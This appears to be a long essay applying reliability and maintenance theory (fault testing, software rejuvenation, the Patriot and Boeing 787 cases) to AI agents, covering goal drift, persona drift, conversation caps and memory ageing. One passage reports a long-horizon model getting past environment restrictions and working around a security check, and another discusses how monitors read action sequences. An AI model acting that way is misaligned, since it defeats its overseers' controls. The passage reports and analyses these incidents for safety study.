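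Testing does much more than the ten-year limit to reduce the time a home goes unprotected. Lee cites a calculation of how long an alarm is out of service over ten years if the household replaces a dead alarm within two weeks of finding it. The total is 33.5 weeks with yearly tests, 5.0 with monthly tests and 3.0 with weekly tests. These figures fit the constant-rate model only for alarms that fail at least once in the ten years, which is about 30% of them. The model's average for all alarms is about 10 weeks with yearly tests, 1.5 with monthly tests and 0.9 with weekly tests. If the household never tests and only replaces the alarm after ten years, the average is 82 weeks. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety describes the ten-year limit as a backup for people who don't test their alarms.

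However, the model leaves out the most common reason alarms fail, which is that they have no power. In a 1992 survey, 25% of installed alarms failed a test, and 60% of those failures were due to disconnected power or to dead or missing batteries. Somebody had almost always cut the power on purpose because of false alarms. If the replacement also goes off whenever somebody cooks, it may not protect the household for long.

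### When the harm comes all at once

In the undetected-fault model, harm builds up for as long as the fault lasts. But some faults do all their damage immediately. For example, an attacker who takes over an agent might use it to copy the whole customer database in the same session. Replacing the agent the next day would not undo this.

If each fault does a single harm H at onset, the average harm per day is H·(1 − e^(−λT))/T, which is slightly higher with short intervals than with long ones. Replacement then costs money without preventing any harm. If a fault does both immediate and accumulating harm, the immediate harm adds about λH per day at any short interval, and the owner can reduce only the accumulating harm.

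Harm also stops accumulating if the fault soon becomes obvious. Lienhardt and colleagues study an aircraft pressure relief valve that fails on average once in 5,000 flight hours. The aircraft needs the valve about every 900 hours, and a failure discovered then costs $150 to repair. If a scheduled check finds the failure first, the repair costs $60. Each check costs $15, and the cheapest interval between checks is 500 hours.

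But this result depends on charging the $15 once for a fleet of ten aircraft. If a check cost $15 for each aircraft, the same formula would favour never checking, because a dead valve is discovered within about 900 hours even without checks, so they prevent little harm.

### When the replacement is faulty too

So far every new unit has been sound. If instead a new unit is faulty with probability q, the share of time spent faulty becomes about

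q + (1 − q)·λT/2.

If 1% of replacements are faulty from the start (q = 1%) and new faults arise on average once per 1,000 days, monthly replacement leaves the system running with an undetected fault about 2.5% of the time. Daily replacement reduces this to 1.05%, at 30 times the cost. No schedule gets below 1%, because every replacement has the same 1% chance of starting out faulty. For an AI model, q depends on how often a misaligned disposition gets through training and the checks before release.

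In the nuclear engineering lecture *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, Golay (2005) uses the same expression for standby equipment. In his example, a component develops one fault per 10,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours. New faults alone make it unavailable 5% of the time. Adding the time lost to tests and repairs raises this to about 7%, and a 2% chance that the component starts with a defect the tests don't examine raises it to 8.7%. Some of these defects come from the maintenance itself, such as a wrongly installed gasket or a tool left inside the component. Golay says that human errors are typically the most important factor.

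If λ is zero, only q remains, and the average share of time spent faulty is the same at every replacement interval. A schedule then adds cost without reducing harm, though it does spread the risk differently. An owner who keeps one unit forever has a 1% chance that it is always faulty. With monthly replacement, the owner will almost certainly have some faulty months over a long enough period, but they will make up only about 1% of the total.

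This assumes that each replacement has an independent chance of being faulty. An AI model restarted from the same weights doesn't, because any flaw in the weights carries over to every restarted instance.

### Testing instead of replacing

Engineers call a scheduled check for undetected faults a failure-finding task. One example is blowing smoke at a detector to see whether the alarm sounds. If the test reveals every fault and the owner replaces only the detectors that fail it, testing every T days leaves a detector faulty for about λT/2 of the time, the same share as replacing it every T days.

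Tests often cost less than replacements, so the owner can test more often. In the running example, if a test costs 0.1, the best interval drops from 14 days to about 4.5. The total cost, including replacing units that fail the test, is about a third of the cost of scheduled replacement. Testing also keeps sound units in service, which matters if new ones are more likely to be faulty.

These advantages depend on whether the test can reveal the fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, list the usual assumptions behind a perfect test: its conditions are identical to those of a real demand, it reveals every dangerous fault without introducing new ones, and repair makes the unit as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes close enough. The assumption about test conditions could fail for the refund agent. If an auditor tests the agent only on small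 claims, it will pass every time, despite the false note about large claims in its memory.

Suppose a test can reveal a fraction p of faults. If the owner tests every τ days and replaces the unit every T days, the share of time spent faulty is about

p·λτ/2 + (1 − p)·λT/2.

Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with one fault per million hours, yearly tests that can reveal 80% of faults, and a full overhaul every ten years. By this formula, the unit is faulty about 1.2% of the time. The 20% of faults that the tests can't reveal account for 71% of that time, because each lasts five years on average instead of six months. Without the overhaul, they could last the whole life of the system unless a demand exposed them.

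Scheduled replacement is therefore most useful against the faults that tests can't reveal. The best replacement interval becomes √(2c/[(1 − p)·λd]). In the running example, tests with 80% coverage lengthen the interval from 14 days to 32. As coverage p approaches 100%, the interval grows without limit.

In *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante prove a related result. For units with a constant failure rate, scheduled replacement can lower costs only if tests sometimes miss faults. In one of their examples, each test has a 90% chance of missing a fault. A test costs 1, a planned replacement costs 5, and leaving a fault in place for one mean lifetime costs 5,000. The best policy is to replace the unit at every inspection, after 5% of its mean life. Their explanation is that a replacement, unlike a test, guarantees a working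 unit, which is true only if q is zero.

An operator also needs to know why a test misses faults. If each run misses a random 90% of them, 22 runs will catch about 90%. If the test can't reveal a certain kind of fault, repeating it won't find those faults. An operator who keeps running the same test on an AI model may therefore become more confident without learning anything about them.

Golay points out that tests can themselves take equipment out of service, wear it out or introduce new defects. In his example, each test takes 25 hours and the interval that minimizes total unavailability is about 716 hours, so testing more often would make the component less available. In the carton machine study, Berrade and colleagues found that in the worst case, false alarms lead maintainers to keep replacing good components with poor ones. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade add in *Imperfect Inspection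 of a System with Unrevealed Failure* that an inspection may be too ineffective to justify its cost.

### Backup units and shared faults

Another way to limit the harm from undetected faults is to run several units at once. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system of three components that works as long as at least two of them do. With one fault per million hours in each component and yearly tests, a single component would be faulty about 0.4% of the time. If faults are independent, the system would be down about 0.008% of the time.

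The benefit shrinks quickly if the components share faults. If 10% of faults disable all three at once, the system is down about 0.05% of the time, and shared faults cause about 87% of that downtime. Three instances of one AI model share any flaw in its weights, so having them check each other's work gives an operator little protection against that flaw. These checks may still protect against a fault confined to one instance, such as a false note in its own memory.

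When faults are independent, the timing of tests also matters. Golay compares two ways of testing a pair of components when either one can keep the system working. For the same number of tests, testing them at evenly staggered times rather than one straight after the other roughly halves the peak probability that both are faulty and lowers the average probability by three-eighths.

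## Scheduled restarts of software that degrades in use

A running program builds up state, meaning the stored data on which its next steps depend, and this state can deteriorate even though the code stays the same. For example, a program might reserve some memory for each customer and never release all of it, so that it eventually runs out. Castelli et al. (2001) list other causes, including file locks that programs never release, fragmented storage, corrupted data and rounding errors that add up. Engineers call the result software ageing. The relevant age is the time since the last restart, and the failure rate can rise with it.

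The remedy is to restart the program before it fails. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines rejuvenation as gracefully terminating an application and immediately restarting it at a clean internal state, and recommends doing this when a server is least busy. Fixing the underlying bug would be better, but *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi) points out that this is not always possible, for instance when the developer lacks access to the source code.

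### When a restart reduces downtime

Huang and colleagues' model has four states. A program starts out healthy and later becomes degraded, meaning it still works but might now fail. From there it either fails or undergoes a planned restart. Repair and restart both return it to the healthy state.

| Transition | Rate | Average time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy to degraded | r₂ | 1/r₂ |
| Degraded to failed | λ | 1/λ |
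| Failed to healthy (repair) | r₁ | 1/r₁ |
| Degraded to restarting | r₄ | 1/r₄ |
| Restarting to healthy | r₃ | 1/r₃ |

To see when restarting pays, compare two extreme policies. If the operator never restarts the program, it runs for 1/r₂ + 1/λ on average and is then down for 1/r₁. If the operator restarts it as soon as it degrades, it runs for 1/r₂ and is down for 1/r₃. The second policy gives less downtime per unit of running time when

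(1/r₃) / (1/r₂) < (1/r₁) / (1/r₂ + 1/λ),

which rearranges to

r₃ > r₁·(1 + r₂/λ).

A planned restart has to be shorter than a repair by enough to make up for the running time it cuts off. *Apparatus and methods for software rejuvenation*, a patent by the same four inventors, Fulton, Huang and colleagues, gives this condition. It is also the classical theory's condition on mean remaining life, with minutes of downtime in place of costs.

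Suppose a program stays healthy for nine days on average, runs degraded for another three, and then crashes and takes an hour to recover. It is healthy for 75% of its life, so a planned restart reduces downtime only if it takes less than 45 minutes. If the program instead ran degraded for 27 days, the healthy share would be 25% and the restart would have to take less than 15 minutes.

The condition doesn't depend on the restart rate r₄, so, as Dohi and colleagues show, the operator should restart the program either as soon as it degrades or never. Restarting after a delay can be best only if the failure rate keeps rising after the program degrades, and in this model that rate is constant.

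All of this assumes that the operator can see when the program degrades. An operator who sees only crashes will still find that the failure rate rises with time since the restart, because a program that has run for longer is more likely to have degraded. A schedule can therefore help, but much less than restarting the program when it degrades. In the first example, with ten-minute restarts, downtime is 5 minutes a day without planned restarts and about 1.1 minutes if the operator restarts the program at the first sign of degradation. The best fixed schedule, a restart about every seven days, reduces downtime only to 4.7 minutes a day, because most of the restarts come too early or too late.

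AT&T used a fixed restart schedule for a system that collected billing data across its long-distance network. According to Fulton and colleagues, the company conservatively set the interval to one week, close to the "base longevity interval" established in testing.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the nearby air base had failed to track the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery's computer ran. The computer had been running for more than 100 hours by the time of the attack.

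The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as 1/3 has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a stored value that was too small by 0.8/2²³, or about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the count stood at 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000, so the error was

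3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

After the radar detected an object, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area in which to look for it next, and ignored everything outside it. The timing error moved this area away from the missile.

| Hours since restart | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
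| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about Mach 5, or 1,700 metres per second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would still be more than 500 metres.

Israeli users had already recorded that the range gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours of running. The shift grew in proportion to running time, and the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. By this estimate, the battery at Dhahran had been unable to track a Scud for about 80 hours when one arrived.

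A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Three reboots a day would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and taken the system out of service for at most four and a half minutes a day. The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack, but it assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long, and it did not calculate the limit. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

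The system aged because its error grew with the count of tenths of a second since startup. A reboot reset both but left the imprecise conversion in the code, so the error started growing again immediately. The Army had originally designed the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving on, and the flaw mattered less in that use.

### The Boeing 787's power-down deadlines

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on each Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. A software counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which sends the unit into a failsafe mode (Federal Register, 2015). The FAA's directive doesn't describe the counter further, but a signed 32-bit counter counting hundredths of a second would overflow after 248.55 days.

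Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing. If an airline powered up the four main control units at the same time, all four would go into failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Having four units gave no protection against this fault. Switching off the whole aircraft resets all four counters but keeps them synchronized, so all four units have the same deadline.

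This schedule could be set without failure statistics because the counter adds no risk until day 248. A power-down on day 120 therefore prevents the failure as well as one on day 10 would. The FAA doesn't give its reason for choosing 120 days, but two intervals total 240 days, so an airline that missed one power-down would still have about a week left when the next came due.

The FAA called the rule an interim action while Boeing developed new software. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required airlines to install that software, after which they could stop the 120-day power-downs. The FAA estimated the labour cost at $85 for each power-down and $425 for the installation. On an aircraft that already had the other necessary updates, the installation therefore cost as much as five power-downs, or about 20 months under the old rule.

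Two years later, the FAA again required repeated power cycling of the 787 as an interim action, this time because of a fault in a different system. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) reports that this system might stop checking for out-of-date flight data after 51 days of continuous power. The loss could go undetected, and if a network switch then failed as well, the pilots' displays might show misleading airspeed, altitude or engine readings. The earlier 120-day interval would have been too long for this fault, because an aircraft under continuous power could have gone up to 69 days without the check.

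In the first case, age affected the number in the counter. Switching off the power reset it to zero, but the code that let it overflow remained until airlines installed the new software. In the second, the monitoring function could fail if the system ran continuously for too long. Power cycling restored the function but didn't remove the defect that made it fail.

### When a restart restores only part of the system

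In both cases, the restart fully renewed the part that had aged, but many restarts are only partial renewals. *Optimization of Two-Granularity Software Rejuvenation Policy Based on the Markov Regenerative Process*, by Ning, Zhao and colleagues, considers software that ages at two levels, the application and the operating system. Restarting only the application does not reverse the ageing of the operating system. A program may also reload old state on purpose. The recovery system in the patent by Fulton and colleagues can save a program's critical memory and restore it after a crash, including any errors in it.

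*A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) gives three models of imperfect maintenance. In the first, each service has probability p of leaving the unit as it was, perhaps because of a wrong adjustment or a bad part, and otherwise makes it as good as new. In the second, each service reduces the unit's age by x days, and in the third, by a fixed proportion. Between services, a technician repairs each failure just enough to get the unit running again, so repairs don't change its failure rate.

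The Weibull unit in the earlier worked example has a rising failure rate (k = 2, with a scale of 100 days), so its expected number of failures between ages a and b is (b² − a²)/100². If a service every 30 days makes the unit as good as new, it fails an average of 30²/100² = 0.09 times per interval.

| Effect of each 30-day service | Expected failures, days 0–360 | Expected failures, days 360–720 |
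|---|---|---|
| As good as new | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% chance of no effect, otherwise as good as new | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Removes two-thirds of the unit's age | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Makes the unit 20 days younger | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| No service | 13.0 | 38.9 |

If each service has a probability p of having no effect, the expected number of failures between services rises and then levels off. For this unit, it settles at (1 + p)/(1 − p) times the number with perfect services, which is 1.5 times for p = 20% and three times for p = 50%. If each service instead makes the unit only 20 days younger, the unit ages by a net 10 days in every interval. After 12 services its effective age is 120 days, and the expected number of failures before the next service is 0.81, nine times the number when it was new. Because the unit keeps ageing, the owner eventually has to replace the whole unit. Nakagawa's second model therefore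 adds a full replacement after a set number of services.

Less effective services can also call for a shorter interval. If each service has a 20% chance of having no effect, the interval that minimizes long-run cost for this unit is 18% shorter than with perfect services, and that cost is 22% higher. An operator who knows only that a restart worked less well than expected might wrongly conclude that restarts should be less frequent.

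The distinction between accumulated state and defects in the code also applies to AI systems. Ending a session clears an agent's accumulated context, but if the next session reloads saved notes, the table suggests that the operator should find out whether the remaining errors level off or keep growing. A flaw in the weights survives every restart, as the Patriot's conversion error did. Restarts can still prevent harm if the flaw, like the Patriot's, does damage only after enough state has built up. If the flaw can cause harm in a fresh session, restarting more often will not remove that risk.

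## Long contexts and drift from the assigned goal

An AI agent's context is the state that builds up during a session. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the model's fixed weights and on everything in the context at that moment. The agent can therefore behave differently at step 200 than at step 1, even though its weights are the same.

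Two mechanisms could make an agent drift from its goal as the context grows. First, the model may give less weight, or attention, to the system prompt (the operator's opening instructions) as more text follows it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models began to lose a persona set by the system prompt within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declined. Second, the agent may imitate its own earlier output, because language models learn to continue text in the way it began. If a refund agent has paid 40 claims without checking a receipt, its context contains 40 examples of skipping the check, which could make it more likely to skip the next one.

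Late in a run, users may be pushing harder or the agent may have reached the difficult part of the task, so a higher failure rate at that stage does not prove that either mechanism is at work. A fresh instance would face the same users and task, so a restart helps only to the extent that the context itself causes the failures.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies the fund owned. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and could buy or sell. The stocks fell into two groups, so an agent could pursue profit or low emissions but not both.

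In one set of 30-quarter runs, the agent kept receiving emails and news stories that favoured the other goal, though none explicitly told it to change. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. With a system prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models scored from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift. The pressure accumulated as the runs went on, so these results can't separate the effect of pressure from that of length.

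Another set of runs varied the length of the history. The agent first had to maximize profit as a temporary step, for up to 64 quarters. It then had to notice that the fund had reached a target and return to reducing emissions. The models drifted more after a longer first phase, even without any pressure, but the amount of drift differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old holdings in the hardest conditions.

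A longer first phase contains both more text and more examples of trading for profit. To separate the two, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with a single message that repeated one token to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and barely rose with length. They then kept the original user messages but replaced the agent's answers with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. They conclude that imitation matters more than distance from the instructions, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

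An agent that imitates random strings can't call its trading tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score. That score reflects a breakdown of competence and isn't evidence that the agent has taken up a different aim. Runs that combined the switch of goals with pressure give better evidence of a changed aim. When Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named a misaligned goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

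Imitation can also keep an agent pursuing its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents with the stricter prompt could withstand 30 quarters of pressure by repeating their own early, correct trades. If so, a context full of good work makes failure less likely, and a scheduled restart would remove that protection.

### Drift inherited from a transcript

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift at each step as

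drift = 0.5 − 0.5·(A − M)/B,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and B is the total budget. A fund wholly in the right stocks scores 0, and one wholly in the wrong stocks scores 1. Over 30 quarters of pressure, with profit as the goal, every newer model stayed at 0 apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini again drifted.

Many of the same models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues took a 30-quarter transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters while the pressure continued. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before they answer, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only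 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

Many of the newer models drifted because of the content of the history they inherited, not its length. They had already worked through 30 quarters of their own history without drifting.

Starting a fresh instance with its predecessor's transcript is therefore not a renewal. In this experiment, the drift often carried over even though the new instances ran on different models that did not drift by themselves. If an operator restarts an agent because its context has grown too long, then pastes in the old transcript so that no work is lost, the restart removes very little. Handing over only the original instructions and a checked list of open tasks would come closer to a renewal, though notes that an agent writes for its successor carry their own risks.

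Menon and colleagues also compared transcripts of different lengths. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary step for 16 or 32 quarters, then had ten quarters in which it should have returned to profit. A newer model then took over. After the 16-quarter version, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reduced drift to zero within ten quarters. After the 32-quarter version, only GPT-5.1 did. The longer transcript also contained more trades of the kind the new model was supposed to stop making, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Menon and colleagues say only that length may influence drift.

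Part of the drift in these runs looks more like unfinished work than a changed aim. Most models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks their predecessor had left. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to use its whole budget. Clearing the context would not have removed these stocks from the fund, so a successor would still have inherited them. The wording of the prompt also mattered, and scheduled restarts would not make an unclear prompt clearer. In the pressure test, GPT-5-mini struggled after the takeover if the prompt didn't say that existing holdings counted towards the budget, and recovered consistently if it did.

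An agent's transcript can keep it pursuing an old goal even if the agent never drifted. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model maximize profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the transcript in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An operator who changes an agent's instructions mid-session may therefore need to clear the context for the change to take effect, however short the session has been.

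Instructions can also conflict even in a very short context. When a user message directly after the system prompt asked for the opposite goal, both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, and a fresh instance would do the same.

Inherited drift was weaker in a hospital simulation. The agents were told to put insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to rank patients by how sick they were. When newer models took over a drifted transcript under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that ranking patients is simpler than trading. They also suggest that models may favour one of the two goals to begin with. A model that goes against its instructions by moving the sickest patients to the front may be acting on values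 it learned in training, which a restart would not change.

### Losing the goal and misapplying it

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides goal drift into two kinds. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the later context. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent fails to connect it to the right object. A refund agent with commitment drift no longer has the rule that large claims need approval, while one with binding drift has the rule but applies it to the wrong claim.

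On Arjmandi's account, binding fails when the goal and its object are far apart in the context, so a restart that shortens the context should help. Commitment can fail even if every context is short, and the remedy is to store the goal outside the model and have ordinary code enforce it.

Arjmandi tested the idea on an agent that plays puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Ordinary code keeps the agent's plan and checks its beliefs, and a language model only makes proposals. When Arjmandi switched off the code that stores the plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 100%, while binding errors stayed at zero. This result comes from one game with three runs per condition, and one of the three runs without the store produced no plan to score. In the runs without the store, software worked out in the background what the full system would have planned and scored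 the agent against that plan, which the agent never saw. An agent would be expected to depart from a plan it has never seen, and the experiment doesn't show that a goal fades as a run gets longer.

The evidence for binding drift is weaker still. Switching off the feature meant to prevent this drift caused no binding errors in this game or a second one, because other code already checked which object each move hit. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs, so it is unclear whether the results would apply to agents that can complete their tasks.

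Other researchers use "goal drift" to mean inefficiency, which is a problem of competence. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a search agent that identifies the actress it needs on its first search and then runs three more searches on the same film. They address this with a second model that watches the agent and intervenes when it goes off track. After training, the second model raised performance on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points, while intervening less than once per task on average. Like the inspection of aircraft parts, this method lets productive runs continue, whereas a fixed limit on run length would interrupt them.

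### Persona drift in conversation

Lu and colleagues measured how far chat models move from their default character, a helpful assistant, during a conversation. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all openly available. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, while it behaved normally and while it played other roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average for the other roles from the average for normal behaviour to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its default character.

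Other AI models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed within their normal range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Every subject had the same 15-turn limit, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what predicts a model's position on the axis. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, models drift over a conversation largely because the users' messages drift, although those messages partly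 respond to what the model has said.

Worn parts do not recover when the load gets lighter, but in one conversation Qwen returned to its normal range without a restart. The user had told the model to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical answers in that role. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it was back in its normal range and refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in about half of the repeated trials.

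Distance from the default character is an imperfect measure of misalignment. The roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across many roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. Still, some conversations turned dangerous. Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions about AI consciousness, and Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

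Lu and colleagues propose correcting a model's position directly, which leaves the context intact. They replace the activations h with

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position they allow. If the model's position h·v is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. In tests with prompts that use role-play to elicit harmful answers, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard benchmarks. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on Qwen and Llama. None of their three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and most of the evidence comes from simulated users.

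### Conversation caps and safeguards in long chats

In February 2023, Microsoft introduced something like a term limit for conversations. *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of Microsoft posts about the preview of its Bing chatbot, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give unsuitable replies when provoked. Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply, and cleared the context at the end of each session. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so the session cap had little effect on most of them.

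Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes two explanations from Microsoft, that very long sessions can confuse the model and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. A long session gives a user more chances to provoke the model, so a cap reduces that risk even if length itself does no damage. According to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, Microsoft later raised the cap to ten turns per session and then to 15, the length at which it had first reported trouble.

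OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) attributes failures more directly to length. It acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the training's influence on the model's replies must be weakening. OpenAI gave no failure rates for short and long conversations. A user in crisis may also become more distressed or insistent over time, so the example doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure from the user.

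Developers may be able to reduce the problem without a cap. OpenAI claimed that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder.

Clearing the context can also do harm. If a user mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another, the new instance may not have access to that information. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was researching how to respond in such cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates intended to recognize risk that emerges gradually. A five-turn cap might remove the early signs needed to detect such risk.

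### Incidents with long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them to a public code repository. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had given up. In another incident, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and stated in its reasoning that it intended to do so.

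These actions were misaligned, since OpenAI had not approved them and had built restrictions to prevent them. It is less clear that the model became more likely to misbehave as it ran. OpenAI emphasizes persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a constant 1% chance of success, about 10% of runs will have at least one success after ten attempts, and 63% will after 100. As with the pumps that failed at a constant rate, replacing the instance after 50 attempts would not help if the new one kept trying at the same task. A time limit would help if it ended the task, or if the model learned from earlier attempts and used that knowledge in later ones.

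OpenAI also reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is closer to ageing. When it trained the new model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. But OpenAI doesn't compare long and short runs of the same task, so its account doesn't show how much forgetting contributed to the incidents. The two conflicting instructions in the Slack case could have misled a model early in a run too.

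OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop after some processes got stuck, which looks more like clumsy troubleshooting than a misaligned aim.

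The monitor reviews whole sequences because each step can look acceptable by itself. Frequent restarts could make this harder by splitting one suspicious sequence into short sessions that each look harmless. An operator who restarts agents on a schedule should keep a log outside the agents' context and let the monitor read it across sessions.

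## Memory that persists between sessions

An agent's persistent memory outlasts the session in which the agent wrote it. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent in March that she has moved house, and the agent writes and stores a note of her new address. When she asks for a refund in June, the software retrieves the note and adds it to the new session's context, and the model uses it to address the cheque. A mistake in writing, storing, retrieving or using the note could send the cheque to the wrong house.

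Zhu and colleagues express the update after each session as

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ),

where Mₜ is the memory before session t, Hₜ is that session's conversation, U is the memory system's updating procedure, and θ stands for its settings, including the model that does the writing. Because the system builds each memory from the previous one, an error from March can still be there in June, and the agent may have based other notes on it. An agent can therefore age over weeks even though its weights never change and every session starts with a fresh context.

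### What AgingBench measured

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure this kind of ageing. They generated long conversation histories between a user and an assistant in six settings, such as research, household planning and software development. In the main tests, the user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and later sessions add similar facts about other people. At up to ten points between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers froze the assistant's memory, asked about the facts and scored the answers by fixed rules. In all, they carried out about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, with ten memory systems and six GPT and Claude models.

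They distinguish four mechanisms. In compression ageing, the agent loses details when it summarizes or rewrites its memory. In interference ageing, the right entry is still in the store, but similar entries crowd it out. In revision ageing, a fact changes and the agent keeps using an old version. Maintenance ageing results from something the operator does to the system, such as replacing the model that updates the memory.

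The table gives results for six of the ten systems, with gpt-6-luna maintaining the memory and answering the questions. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50. Interference is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts still in memory. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave another version. Maintenance is the extra share of facts lost after gpt-4o-mini took over updating the memory at session 30.

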